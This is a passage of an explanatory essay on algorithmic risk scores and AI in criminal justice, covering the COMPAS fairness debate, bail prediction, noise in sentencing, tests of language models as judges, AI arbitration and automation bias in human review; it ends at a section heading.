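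A score can also change the outcome it predicts. Suppose 100 people each have a 40% risk of reoffending, and a treatment programme would lower it to 25%. If the court sends them all on the programme because of their scores, about 25 will reoffend and the model will seem to have overestimated the risk. A new model trained on these records might rate similar people at 25%, so the next court might not order treatment, leaving their risk at 40%. Prison can have the opposite effect. If it makes people lose their jobs and raises their risk after release, a high score may look more accurate because it led to prison.

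### Missing outcomes and the New York bail study

Records don't show whether a jailed defendant would have committed a crime or missed a court date if released. Early repairs also hide whether a machine would have failed, but a mechanic can open up the old bearing, and there is no equivalent check for a prisoner. Released defendants are a poor guide to jailed ones, even when their files look the same, because the judge may have jailed someone for a reason the data don't include, such as a threat made in the courtroom.

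Jon Kleinberg, Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues found a partial solution in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018). They studied 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013 whom a judge had to either release or detain before trial. State law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would fail to appear in court. Judges released about 74% of the defendants, and about 15% of those released missed a court date. The researchers trained a model on some of the released defendants, using their age, current charges and criminal record but not their race, and tested it on others.

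Their method compares lenient judges with stricter ones, whose defendants are similar because chance largely determines who gets which judge. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 out of 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80 out of a similar 100. The researchers know what all 90 did after release. They let the model choose the 10 riskiest to jail, then compare the remaining 80 with the 80 whom the strict judge released. Both groups are the same size, and nobody has to guess what a jailed defendant would have done. In New York, the model chose better than the stricter judges.

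The researchers also simulated replacing all the judges' decisions with the model's. This could have reduced missed court dates by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or reduced the number of people jailed by up to 41.9% with no increase in missed dates. Judges had released almost half of the riskiest 1% of defendants, and 56% of those released then missed a court date. A model that copied the judges' typical decisions also did better than the judges, as Goldberg's formulas had done better than the psychologists.

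This is strong evidence that the model ranked defendants better than the judges did. The 24.7% and 41.9% figures are less certain, because the simulation assumed that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with similar records. The researchers checked how much their conclusions depended on this assumption, but no court let the model decide. Judges may also have had other aims, such as keeping a parent with a sick child out of jail. Releasing that parent would look like a mistake in data on missed court dates.

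### COMPAS and two kinds of fairness

A model can rank people well overall and still treat groups differently. COMPAS, a commercial tool used in many American courts, became the best-known example in 2016. Julia Angwin, Jeff Larson and colleagues at the news organisation ProPublica examined the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and published the results in *Machine Bias*.

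"Machine Bias" (ProPublica, 2016) found that COMPAS made different mistakes for black and white defendants. Among people who did not reoffend within two years, it had rated 44.9% of black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants as medium or high risk. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 28.0% of black defendants and 47.7% of white defendants as low risk.

Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that the scores meant nearly the same thing for black and white defendants. Of the people rated medium or high, 63% of black defendants and 59% of white defendants had reoffended. A judge could therefore draw about the same conclusion from such a rating whatever the defendant's race.

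Both sides' figures were correct. In *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017), the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed why the two kinds of fairness conflict, and Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result for scores with many levels. Suppose a model rates people as either high risk, with a 60% chance of reoffending, or low risk, with a 20% chance, and these probabilities are exactly right in each of two groups of 100 people.

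| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Rated high risk | 50 | 25 |
| of whom reoffend | 30 | 15 |
| Rated low risk | 50 | 75 |
| of whom reoffend | 10 | 15 |
| Overall reoffending rate | 40% | 30% |
| Non-reoffenders wrongly rated high | 20 of 60 (33%) | 10 of 70 (14%) |
| Reoffenders wrongly rated low | 10 of 40 (25%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |

The model is perfectly calibrated for both groups, yet someone in group A who will not reoffend is more than twice as likely to get a high rating as a similar person in group B. Chouldechova's equation shows that this is not an accident of the numbers. Let p be the group's reoffending rate, v the share of people rated high who reoffend, and m the share of reoffenders whom the model misses. Then

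share of non-reoffenders rated high = p / (1 − p) × (1 − v) / v × (1 − m).

If v and m are the same in both groups but the reoffending rate, p, is different, the left-hand side must also differ, unless the predictions are perfect or the model identifies none of the reoffenders.

A developer could equalise one error rate by changing some people's ratings. Moving 29 of the 50 high-rated people in group A to the low band would cut the share of its non-reoffenders rated high to 14%. But about 35% of group A's low band would then reoffend, compared with 20% of group B's, so "low risk" would mean different things for the two groups.

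Which kind of fairness matters more depends on what the score is used for. If a high rating leads to an offer of drug treatment, calibration seems more important, because it directs places to the people most likely to need them. If a high rating leads to jail, people who would not have reoffended have a strong complaint when their group is wrongly rated high-risk more often. Choosing between the two kinds of fairness is a judgement call. Better data could reduce the conflict between them, since part of the difference in recorded reoffending rates may come from using arrests as a proxy for reoffending. In Broward County, the recorded rates were about 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants, but arrests also depend on where police look for crime.

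COMPAS was not very accurate for either group. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid reported in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (2018) that COMPAS was right about 65% of the time. A formula that used only the defendant's age and number of previous convictions was as accurate. A court that uses this formula loses little accuracy, and a defendant can check its result by hand.

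### Should a prediction decide?

Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan object to the whole approach in *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023). Their target is any system that uses machine learning to predict a person's future and then decides how to treat that person on the basis of the prediction. They argue that seven problems keep recurring:

- A good prediction does not show which action would help.
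- The label differs from what the organisation cares about.
- The people the system meets differ from those in its training data.
- Some outcomes are hard to predict however much data there is.
- The system works less well for some groups.
- People have no effective way to contest the decision.
- People change their behaviour to get a better score.

OxRec clearly had the first three, and its AUC of 0.68 is an example of the fourth. The researchers examined eight prominent systems, including COMPAS, and concluded that small technical changes would not fix the problems. They want developers to justify such a system before anyone uses it, instead of leaving critics to prove it does harm.

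New York's judges had to guess who would miss a court date, but the city could also make people less likely to miss one, without predicting anything about any individual. In *Behavioral Nudges Reduce Failure to Appear for Court* (2020), Alissa Fishbane, Aurelie Ouss and Anuj Shah tested two ways of doing this on people summoned for minor offences. A clearer summons form reduced missed dates by 13%, and text-message reminders reduced them by 21%.

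Defenders of prediction reply that judges and probation officers have most of the same problems. They also predict from incomplete information and without learning what happened to the people they detained, and the New York study suggests that they predict less accurately than a model. This is a good argument for using a model where the law already makes the decision depend on a forecast, as with bail. It is less persuasive where the decision has other purposes, because a more accurate forecast may get more weight than it deserves.

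Developers can fix some of the seven problems. The Dutch services could retrain OxRec, show each person which answers raised the score, and let them correct mistakes. An organisation could also measure what its actions achieve, for example by offering scarce treatment places at random among people with similar scores. These are good reforms, but they don't help someone wrongly predicted to reoffend, so the consequences of a high score matter too. That person may lose years if refused release, but only a few afternoons if offered a course.

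### Louisiana and Michigan

Under a Louisiana law passed in 2024, a prisoner can go before the parole board only if a scoring system called TIGER rates them as low risk, so a score alone can keep a person in prison. In 2025, Richard Webster reported for ProPublica and the local newsroom Verite News that about 13,000 people, nearly half of the state's prisoners, had moderate or high ratings, although some of them would not have been eligible for parole anyway.

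Calvin Alexander was 70, nearly blind and in a wheelchair, and had served more than half of a 20-year sentence for drug offences. He had taken anger management classes, learned a trade and kept a clean disciplinary record. Two months before his parole hearing, prison officials wrote to him that TIGER had rated him a moderate risk and that he was no longer eligible. The score depends largely on facts that a prisoner can't change, such as a criminal record, and ignores efforts at rehabilitation.

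TIGER is a simple formula, but it has more autonomy than most advanced AI agents. Once it rates a prisoner moderate, the board cannot hear the case, so nobody can point out that the prisoner is blind. It can only decide against parole, because the board can still refuse someone rated low. Because nobody can overrule a moderate rating, the system would fail the Council on Criminal Justice's screening. If the moderate band resembled OxRec's medium one, most of the people it bars would not reoffend within two years. Louisiana could fix this and keep the score by letting the board hear everyone who is otherwise eligible, with the rating as one piece of evidence.

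Michigan's prison classification pilot, which began in December 2026, helps determine which of four security levels a prisoner belongs in, a smaller decision than when they leave. Cartwright explains that the new system uses data the prison updates continuously, whereas the old one relied on information collected at scheduled reviews. A prisoner whose behaviour improves could therefore move to a lower level sooner. TIGER makes this kind of progress difficult because it relies on fixed facts. The state has not announced whether staff can override the pilot system's result, so it is still unclear how autonomous the system is.

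*Is AI deciding who's dangerous in Michigan prisons?* (Knutsson, 2026) reports that Recidiviz, the nonprofit that helped to build the system, says the system follows rules and doesn't use AI to classify prisoners. Whether it uses AI matters less than it might seem, because Robodebt also followed rules, and TIGER shows how much power a simple score can have. Prisoners have more reason to ask what the rules are, who has tested them and who can overrule them.

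Reports also disagree about what the state promises. The 30% that Cartwright reports is an increase in accuracy, while Daily Press' *State launches new prisoner classification system, goal to reduce inmate violence* (2026) describes a goal of reducing the risk of violence by 30%. More accurate predictions prevent assaults only if the prison uses them well. If it moves the riskiest prisoners to stricter units, where they have fewer opportunities for violence, the predictions may look less accurate.

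Michigan could test the accuracy and safety claims separately. To measure accuracy, it could first run the new system in shadow mode, without acting on its predictions, and see whether it predicts violence better than the old one. To measure safety, it would have to compare the pilot prisons with similar ones that keep the old system, because assault numbers are already changing. CBS News reports 355 assaults on Michigan prison staff in 2025, up from 299 the year before. The test would also need time. If the pilot prisons normally had 60 assaults a year, a 30% reduction would prevent 18, but the total could easily change by 15 from one year to the next by chance.

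## Passing sentence

Suppose a court has a well-calibrated forecast that the burglar has a 40% chance of being arrested again within two years. The judge still has to decide what the burglary deserves and what the sentence should achieve. England's Sentencing Act 2020 gives courts five unranked purposes to consider when sentencing adults: punishment, reducing crime (including by deterrence), rehabilitation, protecting the public, and making amends to victims.

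The forecast is most relevant to protecting the public. It helps with rehabilitation only if someone has also estimated how each possible sentence would change the risk. It doesn't help with punishment, which depends on what the burglar has already done.

### Blame, mitigation and reasons

How much punishment someone deserves depends on the harm they did and how much they were to blame for it. A burglar who watched a house for a week is more to blame than one who climbed through an open window on impulse, even if both took the same laptop. Courts also consider mitigation, which means facts that support a lighter sentence. Some of these facts reduce blame, such as a threat from a drug dealer. Others are unrelated to blame, as when a judge decides against prison because the burglar is the only carer of a small child.

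The same fact can increase a person's risk of reoffending and reduce their blame. Drug misuse raises a person's OxRec score, but a court may accept addiction as a partial excuse. Young people reoffend more often than adults, and courts usually consider them less blameworthy. A court that converted risk scores directly into prison time would therefore punish some people more severely because of facts that make them less to blame.

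The judge also has to give reasons, so that the burglar and the victim know why the court chose the sentence and an appeal court can check it. In July 2026, England's Court of Appeal sentenced two fifteen-year-old boys to four years in custody for rape and other sexual offences (To, 2026, *UK dispatch*). An earlier judge had spared them custody, which the appeal court called "unduly lenient". So a sentence can be wrong in law even though sentencing is a judgement call. But the law often leaves a wide range of defensible sentences.

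### One burglar, two sentences

Suppose the law allows the burglar either a year in prison or a two-year community order with unpaid work, a curfew and drug treatment. Two judges read the same file. They agree on all the facts and forecasts, and on a score from 0 to 10 for how well each sentence would serve each purpose. The burglar has already returned the stolen goods, so they leave out the purpose of making amends. They disagree only about how much each purpose matters.

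| Purpose | Prison | Community order | Judge A's weight | Judge B's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punishment | 8 | 4 | 50% | 30% |
| Deterring others | 5 | 4 | 10% | 10% |
| Protecting the public | 6 | 5 | 20% | 20% |
| Rehabilitation | 2 | 8 | 20% | 40% |

Multiplying each rating by its weight and adding the results gives Judge A 6.1 for prison and 5.0 for the community order, and gives Judge B 4.9 and 5.8. Judge A therefore sends the burglar to prison, while Judge B imposes the community order. If deterrence and protection keep their weights, the choice of sentence changes when punishment's weight passes 39%.

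Both judges can defend their choice. Judge A can argue that breaking into a home where a family is asleep deserves prison, and Judge B that the next family is better off if the burglar stops taking drugs.

New evidence could end the disagreement by changing the ratings. If studies showed that the drug treatment rarely worked, the judges might lower the community order's rating for rehabilitation from 8 to 3, and both would then choose prison. A machine that made better forecasts would help here.

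But no later event can show which weights were right. Suppose Judge B's sentence goes ahead and the burglar breaks into another house seven months later. If both judges had put the chance of this at three in ten, neither has a reason to change their weights. Following a thousand similar burglars would improve the forecast but wouldn't show how much rehabilitation should count compared with punishment.

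Real judges rarely do sums like these, and rating a year in prison at 8 for punishment is itself a judgement, so they have even more to disagree about.

### Unequal sentences for the same crime

The best argument for using machines in sentencing is that a defendant's sentence depends partly on the judge, who is often assigned by chance. In 1974 Anthony Partridge and William Eldridge reported a study in which 50 American federal judges sentenced the same defendants from identical written reports. The sentences for a heroin dealer ranged from one year to ten, and those for a bank robber from five years to eighteen. In an extortion case, one judge chose 20 years in prison and a $65,000 fine, while another chose three years and no fine. In 16 of 20 cases, the judges disagreed about whether to send the defendant to prison.

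Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call such unwanted variation "noise" in their 2021 book of that name. They analyse a later study in which 208 federal judges considered 16 hypothetical cases. The average sentence was seven years, and two randomly chosen judges differed by an average of 3.8 years on the same case. The book divides this variation into two parts:

system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise².

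Some judges are harsher than others overall, which produces level noise. Judges also differ about which cases deserve harsher treatment, and this produces pattern noise. One judge might be severe with fraudsters and lenient with burglars. Each type of noise had a standard deviation of 2.4 years, which gives a combined standard deviation of about 3.4 years.

Some of this variation, like the disagreement between Judges A and B, comes from considered views about the purpose of sentencing. Calling it noise makes it sound like measurement error. But the burglar still has a fair complaint, because a year in prison should not depend on which judge hears the case.

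Judges may take less care over a hypothetical case than a real one, so these studies could exaggerate the problem. Andrzej Uhl and Justin Pickett found a better test in Poland, where several hundred candidates taking a judicial exam each sentenced the same offender from a detailed case file. *Noise in judicial decision-making* (2025) explains that the task takes 390 minutes and affects the candidates' careers, so they have good reason to concentrate.

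The candidates still disagreed. According to the Cambridge Institute of Criminology, 54% chose a suspended prison sentence for one offender, 30% community service, 9% immediate prison and 5% a fine. At these rates, two randomly chosen candidates would pick different types of sentence about 61% of the time. Given the same burglary case, some candidates chose probation and others a year in prison. The candidates were at the start of their careers, so experienced judges might agree more often, but the older American studies give little reason to expect that.

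Courts can reduce disparity without AI. In 1987 the United States introduced guidelines that set a narrow range of sentences for each combination of offence and criminal record. One study found that the expected difference between two judges' sentences fell from 4.9 months to 3.9 after the guidelines were introduced. Many judges complained that the guidelines stopped them from considering individual circumstances. The Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory in 2005, and differences between judges grew again.

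A machine could make sentencing much more consistent, because the same program can sentence every burglar in the country and doesn't get tired. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, adds that human judges seem to give too much weight to the most striking features of a case.

Speed is a weaker argument for using machines to choose sentences. Nearly 80,000 cases were waiting in the Crown Court in England and Wales in late 2025, and some victims wait years. Choosing each sentence a few minutes faster would do little to shorten the queue, because much of the delay comes from trials, which need courtrooms, lawyers and witnesses.

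### Judging the judge by the decisions

The law professor Eugene Volokh argued in 2019 that we should assess an AI judge by the quality of its decisions, regardless of how it reaches them. He proposed a test in which a program and several human judges write opinions on the same cases, and experienced evaluators rate the opinions without knowing who wrote them. Volokh thinks there is a good case for using the program if its opinions are at least as persuasive as the average judge's. Yu and colleagues tested MYCIN's prescriptions in much the same way.

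Volokh chose persuasiveness as the standard because evaluators often can't agree on a correct answer. This makes the test usable for sentencing. But if Judges A and B both wrote excellent opinions, a panel might rate them equally. A program that passed by arguing well for prison could have passed just as easily by arguing for the community order. So the test can show that the program writes as well as a judge, but not whether it should choose prison or the community order.

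Volokh could reply that the same is true of human judges. We appoint them without proof that they weigh considerations correctly, and we accept their decisions if they give competent arguments for them. To reject the machine, a critic therefore has to identify something valuable about human judges that doesn't appear in their written decisions.

### What a human judge might add

Joseph Weizenbaum, who created the early chatbot ELIZA, tried to identify it in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). McCarthy had asked what judges know that we cannot tell a computer. Weizenbaum replied that the important question is whether we ought to give computers the task, even if they can do it. He distinguished calculating from choosing. In the burglar's case, multiplying the ratings by the weights is calculation, but deciding whether punishment should count for 50% or 30% is a choice, and somebody has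 to take responsibility for it.

A legislature could make this choice in advance by debating the weights, publishing them and having a program apply them to everyone. This would arguably be more democratic than leaving the weights to whichever judge is available. But it works only for cases the legislature foresaw. Suppose someone breaks into an empty cottage during a blizzard and takes some food. The published weights for burglary might produce a prison sentence that nobody who voted for them would want, so someone would need the power to depart from the weights.

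In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith similarly distinguishes reckoning, the information processing at which computers excel, from judgement. Judgement also requires a commitment to getting the real situation right, including a willingness to abandon one's categories when they don't fit. For example, a burglar's file might list "no fixed address" as a risk factor when the burglar had left home to escape a violent parent. A judge in Smith's sense cares whether the file gives a true picture of the person.

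It's hard to test whether a system has this commitment, and a tired judge with thirty cases to hear may not show much of it either. If a language model asks about the missing explanation, the burglar benefits whether or not the model has the commitment. Smith's view is more useful as a warning about unusual cases, where a system that relies on familiar patterns may go wrong. Models in *Humanity's First Exam* occasionally treated an altered puzzle as the familiar one, and a court would need to know how often this happens in its own cases.

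Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson make a different objection in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019). They argue that in a democracy, a judge should be someone who could also be judged. A human judge is subject to the same criminal law as the burglar and could in principle be tried under it. A machine can't go to prison or lose its family, so it can never be in the burglar's position. This objection would apply even if the machine always chose the sentence a good judge would choose.

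Few judges will ever face a burglary charge, and many have never been poor or addicted to drugs. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson can reply that their argument is about equal standing, which doesn't depend on how likely a judge is to end up in the defendant's place. But if the legislature sets the weights, legislators make the important choice, and they live under the law. The objection is therefore stronger against a model that learned its weights from data than against a program that applies published ones.

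A judge is also accountable for a sentence in a way that a program can't be. The judge signs the decision, hears the burglar's objections and can face discipline for misconduct. The state could name an official to answer for the program's decisions, but that official would need enough time and authority to change the sentence.

Finally, punishment expresses blame. The philosopher Joel Feinberg pointed out in 1965 that this distinguishes a punishment from a mere cost, such as a parking charge. A program can print "what you did was seriously wrong", but it isn't a member of the community that the burglar wronged. Someone could object that the judge only conveys the state's blame, which a program could do too. This seems reasonable for a posted speeding fine, which expresses little blame. But when the state takes away a year of someone's life, it owes them a hearing before a person who can listen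 to what they say and may be moved by it.

These arguments don't show that human judges choose better sentences. The case for keeping human judges is strongest where a sentence is severe and the law gives them wide discretion, but that is also where disparity in sentencing does the most damage. The law professor Eric Posner accepts that some cases are very close. In a lecture described in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, he still wanted "a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it", though a defendant may be less willing to accept a sentence decided that way.

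### Two tests of following the law

Posner and Shivam Saran have compared language models with real judges in two experiments. In one, reported in *Judge AI* (2026), they gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a war crimes appeal that other researchers had already put to 31 federal judges. A military commander had supplied an army that committed atrocities. The question on appeal was whether the prosecution had to prove that the commander aimed this help specifically at the crimes.

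The case had four versions. In two, an earlier decision supported the conviction, and in the other two it supported reversal. The commander was either remorseful and working for reconciliation or openly contemptuous of the court, which should have made no difference to the legal question.

GPT-4o decided each version 25 times. It tended to follow the earlier decision, and the commander's attitude had no significant effect. When the earlier decision supported the conviction but the commander was sympathetic, GPT-4o upheld the conviction every time, while only about 40% of the judges did. The judges were more lenient with sympathetic commanders overall, but none mentioned sympathy in their written reasons.

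The trial judgment was too long for GPT-4o to read, so it worked from summaries that may have left out some of the sympathetic details. This may partly explain why sympathy did not affect its decisions. Several later models read everything, and the commander's attitude affected the result in half of their test runs. In one case, conviction was more likely when the commander was sympathetic.

Posner and Saran also note that GPT-4o behaved more like law students than like judges. They take this as a sign that it was a worse judge, since few people would want students to replace judges. That doesn't follow, because students could be right to follow precedent in this case even if they lack the experience to run a trial or assess a witness.

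The second experiment, in Posner and Saran's *Silicon Formalism* (2026), repeated a test in which 61 federal judges had to decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law applied to a car accident. The injured passenger had suffered $750,000 of harm such as pain and disfigurement. Nebraska allowed the full amount, while the version of Kansas law used in the test allowed only $250,000. Some judges had to follow a Wyoming rule that applies the law of the place where the accident happened. Others had to follow a looser South Dakota standard that applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which the test's designers took to mean the state where both people had lived.

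OpenAI's GPT-5 gave the legally correct answer in all 200 attempts, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%. Of the judges, who had 50 minutes and no clerks to help them, 52% gave the correct answer. They seem to have disliked the limit on compensation, because 69% of them chose Nebraska law when only 54% should have.

The gap between GPT-5 and the judges may be smaller than it looks. Posner and Saran doubt that the South Dakota standard has only one correct answer, since it lets a court consider several connections with each state. The Wyoming rule doesn't allow this, and the judges averaged about 77% across the four versions that used it, so GPT-5 was still clearly more accurate on the simpler question.

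An older model, GPT-4.1, shows why consistency isn't enough. It scored 50%, about the same as the judges, even though it always followed the South Dakota standard and never the Wyoming rule, apparently because it always applied the law of the state where the two people had lived.

Neither experiment tested sentencing. The first was about what the prosecution had to prove, and the second was about compensation in a civil case. Each had two possible answers, and the designers had decided in advance which one the law supported. No such answer exists for Judges A and B. Remorse was irrelevant to the question in the war crimes appeal, but it can be a good reason for a lighter sentence, so a model that always ignored it would be bad at sentencing.

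Even applying a legal rule can require a value judgement. *Against AI Jurisprudence* (Pruss and Allen, 2025) discusses a park sign that bans "vehicles". A language model may predict accurately whether most people would call a pushchair a vehicle, but a court also has to consider what the ban is for. Or suppose the law punishes burglary of a "home" more severely, and a burglar breaks into a caravan where a family spends August. A survey of how people use the word would help, but the judge would still have to decide whether the family deserves the extra protection.

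Pruss and Allen are responding to Kevin Newsom, a federal appeal judge who suggested that language models might help courts find the ordinary meaning of words. Newsom had consulted one about whether installing a trampoline counted as "landscaping". Even so, Newsom was on a panel whose members agreed that such models should not have the final say in a legal dispute, according to Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT replace judges?*

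### Asking a language model for a sentence

A few recent studies have tested sentencing directly. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) gave GPT, Gemini and Claude two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence, and compared their sentences with those of 123 retired judges. The models' sentences varied much less than the judges'. They were also closer to the judges' average than the individual judges' sentences were, and the study suggests that this could make the models more accurate.

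The first finding is useful, but the second is weak evidence of accuracy. Suppose five judges choose sentences of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 years. Their average is 4 years, and they differ from it by 2.4 years on average. A program that always answered "4 years" would match the average without reading the case. Being close to the average shows that a model resembles a typical judge, which is valuable if the goal is to treat like cases alike.

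Averaging made Goldberg's psychologists more accurate because each patient had a correct diagnosis and the psychologists' random errors partly cancelled out. Averaging has no such advantage when judges disagree because their values differ. If Judge A would give the burglar a year in prison and Judge B would give a community order, the average is six months in prison, which would satisfy neither judge. The burglar might lose a job in that time and still be unable to finish drug treatment.

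A pilot study of real cases, *Comparing AI and Human judges* (2026), also found that models gave consistent answers across repeated runs and across different models. Their sentences correlated strongly with the courts' sentences and were about as severe. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) found that people disagreed with each other much more than models did about how to fill gaps in contracts. Agreement among models would make sentences more equal, but it would also make a second model less useful for checking the first, because both could make the same mistake.

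Results from China were much worse. In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models on cases drawn from 1,100 real judgments. They changed one legally irrelevant detail at a time, such as the defendant's sex or the level of the court. On average, this altered the sentence in more than 15% of cases. Some of this variation was random, but 14 of the 15 models in the main test also showed systematic bias.

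The biases often matched those earlier research had found in real courts. Models that responded to a defendant's sex usually treated women more leniently, and those that responded to household registration tended to give people from rural areas longer sentences. Models whose sentences were closer to the real ones were also more biased, as would be expected if the real sentences contain bias.

The models also missed the courts' sentences by more than five years on average, and the average error was 219% of the real sentence. A sentence can't be more than 100% too short, so errors this large must come mainly from sentences that were far too long. Hu and colleagues mostly used small and medium-sized models that did not reason before answering, so current models may do better. But newer models in the study were no less biased than older ones.

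The studies used different countries, crimes and models, so they don't show how well a particular model would do in a particular court. A court would have to test the model on its own cases, including pairs that differ only in a detail that shouldn't matter.

One advantage of machines is that they are easier to test for bias. Suppose half of a country's judges add two months to the sentences of rural defendants and the other half add nothing. A model that added one month to every rural defendant's sentence would do the same total harm. But researchers could discover the model's bias in an afternoon by changing only the defendant's address in a few hundred case files and comparing the sentences, and a correction would apply everywhere. Finding out which judges are biased could take years, because no two of their cases are identical.

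### Why a predicted sentence still needs a reason

Researchers have also trained models to predict court decisions, in a field called legal judgment prediction. They use supervised learning, with the facts of each past case as the input and the judge's decision, such as the length of the prison sentence, as the known answer.

Some newer systems divide the task into steps. *Multi-Source Retrieval and Reasoning for Legal Sentencing Prediction* (2026) describes one for Chinese cases that first identifies the facts relevant to the sentence. During training, a second language model scores how well it identifies them. Three legal experts also rated this step in 200 cases, and their ratings correlated with the second model's. This is a sensible check on whether the system found the right facts, but it doesn't test whether the courts weighed them correctly.

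In bail cases, a model that copied judges' typical decisions could do better than the judges because there was an outcome to compare the decisions with. Sentencing has no comparable outcome, so copying past sentences more consistently doesn't make new ones more correct.

Suppose judges sent 600 of the last 1,000 similar burglars to prison and gave the other 400 community orders. A model trained on these cases might correctly predict prison with 60% confidence. If courts then adopt its most likely answer, the next 1,000 such burglars will all go to prison. A new model trained on those cases will predict prison with nearly 100% confidence. Judge B's view will have disappeared from the data, although nobody has offered a new argument against it.

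Past sentences have some authority because treating like cases alike is part of justice. A burglar can reasonably object to a sentence three times longer than usual, and the judge can answer by pointing to something that makes the case more serious. But if the only reason given is that most judges would impose the same sentence, the burglar can dispute only the statistics. That reason also can't justify a practice that was unfair from the start, such as longer sentences for people from rural areas.

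A language model can write a page of reasons for its prediction, but Posner doubts that these reasons produce the decision. The same doubt applies to the judges in the war crimes experiment, whose written reasons left out the sympathy that seems to have influenced them. With a model, researchers can at least check by removing a stated reason from the file and seeing whether the sentence changes, though a reason that affects the sentence can still be a bad one.

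South Korea's Supreme Court adopted a plan for AI in December 2025 that includes improving the sentencing system and assessing the risk of reoffending. In *Governing Adjudication with AI*, Sungsoo Choi and Taeyeon Oh (2026) reviewed Korean research on predicting judgments and found no study written jointly by an engineer and a lawyer. They want developers to build in legal principles from the start, including that punishment must match blame and that courts must give reasons. They also recommend predicting guilt, the applicable law and the sentence separately. This would help a court see whether a model's long proposed sentence resulted from a more serious predicted offence or from a harsher sentence for the same offence.

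### Small disputes and AI arbitrators

The case for machine decisions is stronger in some private disputes. In arbitration, two parties agree to let someone other than a court settle their dispute. The American Arbitration Association, a nonprofit that runs such cases, introduced an AI arbitrator in November 2025 for construction disputes argued entirely in writing. The system reads the documents, sets out each side's claims and drafts a decision. A human arbitrator then reviews the draft and makes the final decision, so the system does not decide cases on its own.

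Bridget McCormack, a former chief justice of Michigan, heads the association. In *All rise for JudgeGPT*, Feiner describes her work on the project and notes that such a system would make mistakes, as judges do, but would have time for all its cases. The University of Chicago Law School reports that such platforms could make decisions faster and much cheaper.

Low cost matters most when the sum in dispute is small. Suppose a homeowner withholds $6,000 from a builder because the new roof leaks, and a human arbitrator and lawyers would cost the builder $5,000. The builder will probably give up, even with a good case. If an AI arbitrator costs $300, the builder can afford a decision. The AI arbitrator will get some decisions wrong, but without it the builder would probably get nothing.

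Mistakes are also easier to accept in such a dispute than in the burglar's case. The main question is whether the roof meets the contract, which a surveyor can check. If the decision is wrong, money can usually put it right, whereas nobody can give the burglar back a year spent in prison. The arbitrator doesn't have to blame anyone or decide what punishment is for. But some contract disputes depend on vague standards such as "reasonable care", and these need more human attention.

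Posner and Saran similarly suggest that AI might settle low-stakes court disputes where it can apply a rule mechanically and society broadly accepts the result, with human judges able to review its decisions.

The parties to an arbitration have also agreed to it, at least formally. Two construction companies with lawyers can decide for themselves whether a cheaper decision is worth a higher risk of error, but a homeowner who signed the builder's standard contract may never have noticed the clause about AI. An arbitration service could ask both sides to consent again once a dispute begins, and provide a human arbitrator at the same price to anyone who prefers one.

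## When a person keeps the final decision

A human arbitrator reviews every decision that the American Arbitration Association's AI drafts. Dutch probation officers can depart from OxRec's score, and judges can ignore both the score and the officer's advice. Both examples follow the usual compromise, where a person decides with a machine's advice. Whether this works depends on how people use the advice, which researchers have tested in courts, hospitals and laboratories.

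### When a check improves the result

A reviewer can correct the machine's mistakes but can also overrule it when it is right. Let e be the share of cases the machine gets wrong, c the share of those mistakes that the reviewer corrects, and o the share of the machine's correct answers that the reviewer spoils. The final error rate is

e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × o.

Review therefore reduces errors only if e × c is greater than (1 − e) × o.

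A person who reviews a machine's decisions can introduce more errors than they correct. If the machine is wrong in 10% of cases, a reviewer who corrects half of its mistakes but spoils 3% of its correct answers lowers the error rate to 7.7%. If the reviewer spoils 8% of the correct answers, the error rate rises to 12.2%. It gets harder for review to reduce errors as machines improve. When the machine is wrong in only 1% of cases, a reviewer who corrects half of its mistakes must spoil fewer than about one correct answer in 200 to lower the error rate. A review that adds errors can still be worthwhile if the mistakes it catches are much more serious than the ones it introduces.

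Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, makes a person less likely to catch the machine's mistakes. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues measured it in 2023 by asking 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which the researchers had made wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

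### How probation officers learned to follow the score

Dutch probation officers estimate a person's risk themselves as well as filling in OxRec. Their training material said that the score only supports their judgement and that they may depart from it. But a training podcast quoted in *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* compared an officer's own judgement to tossing a coin. If an officer thinks the risk is medium when OxRec rates it low, the podcast suggested checking whether the percentage is a point or two from the medium band, and adjusting the professional judgement to fit.

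The software also encouraged officers to follow the OxRec score. They had to use OxRec in every case, and the program automatically copied the result into their report. It displayed the score immediately before they entered their own verdict. The Inspectorate warns that this can cause anchoring, in which a number people have just seen pulls their own estimate towards it. Officers who departed from the score had to give reasons.

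The Inspectorate interviewed five officers. Some said that they gave OxRec as much weight as their own estimate, that it could be decisive when they were unsure, and that it left them with less to think about and justify. Others said they still had to justify their estimate in full and could depart from the score.

In 2023 and 2024, the officers' verdict matched the score in 78% of cases. Two competent assessments of the same person should often agree, so this doesn't prove that the officers copied the score. But OxRec produced wrong probabilities throughout those years, and tens of thousands of human reviews did not expose the faults. The services could measure how much the score sways officers by having them record their own estimate before seeing it, then counting how often they revise that estimate and in which direction.

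### A randomised trial in bail hearings

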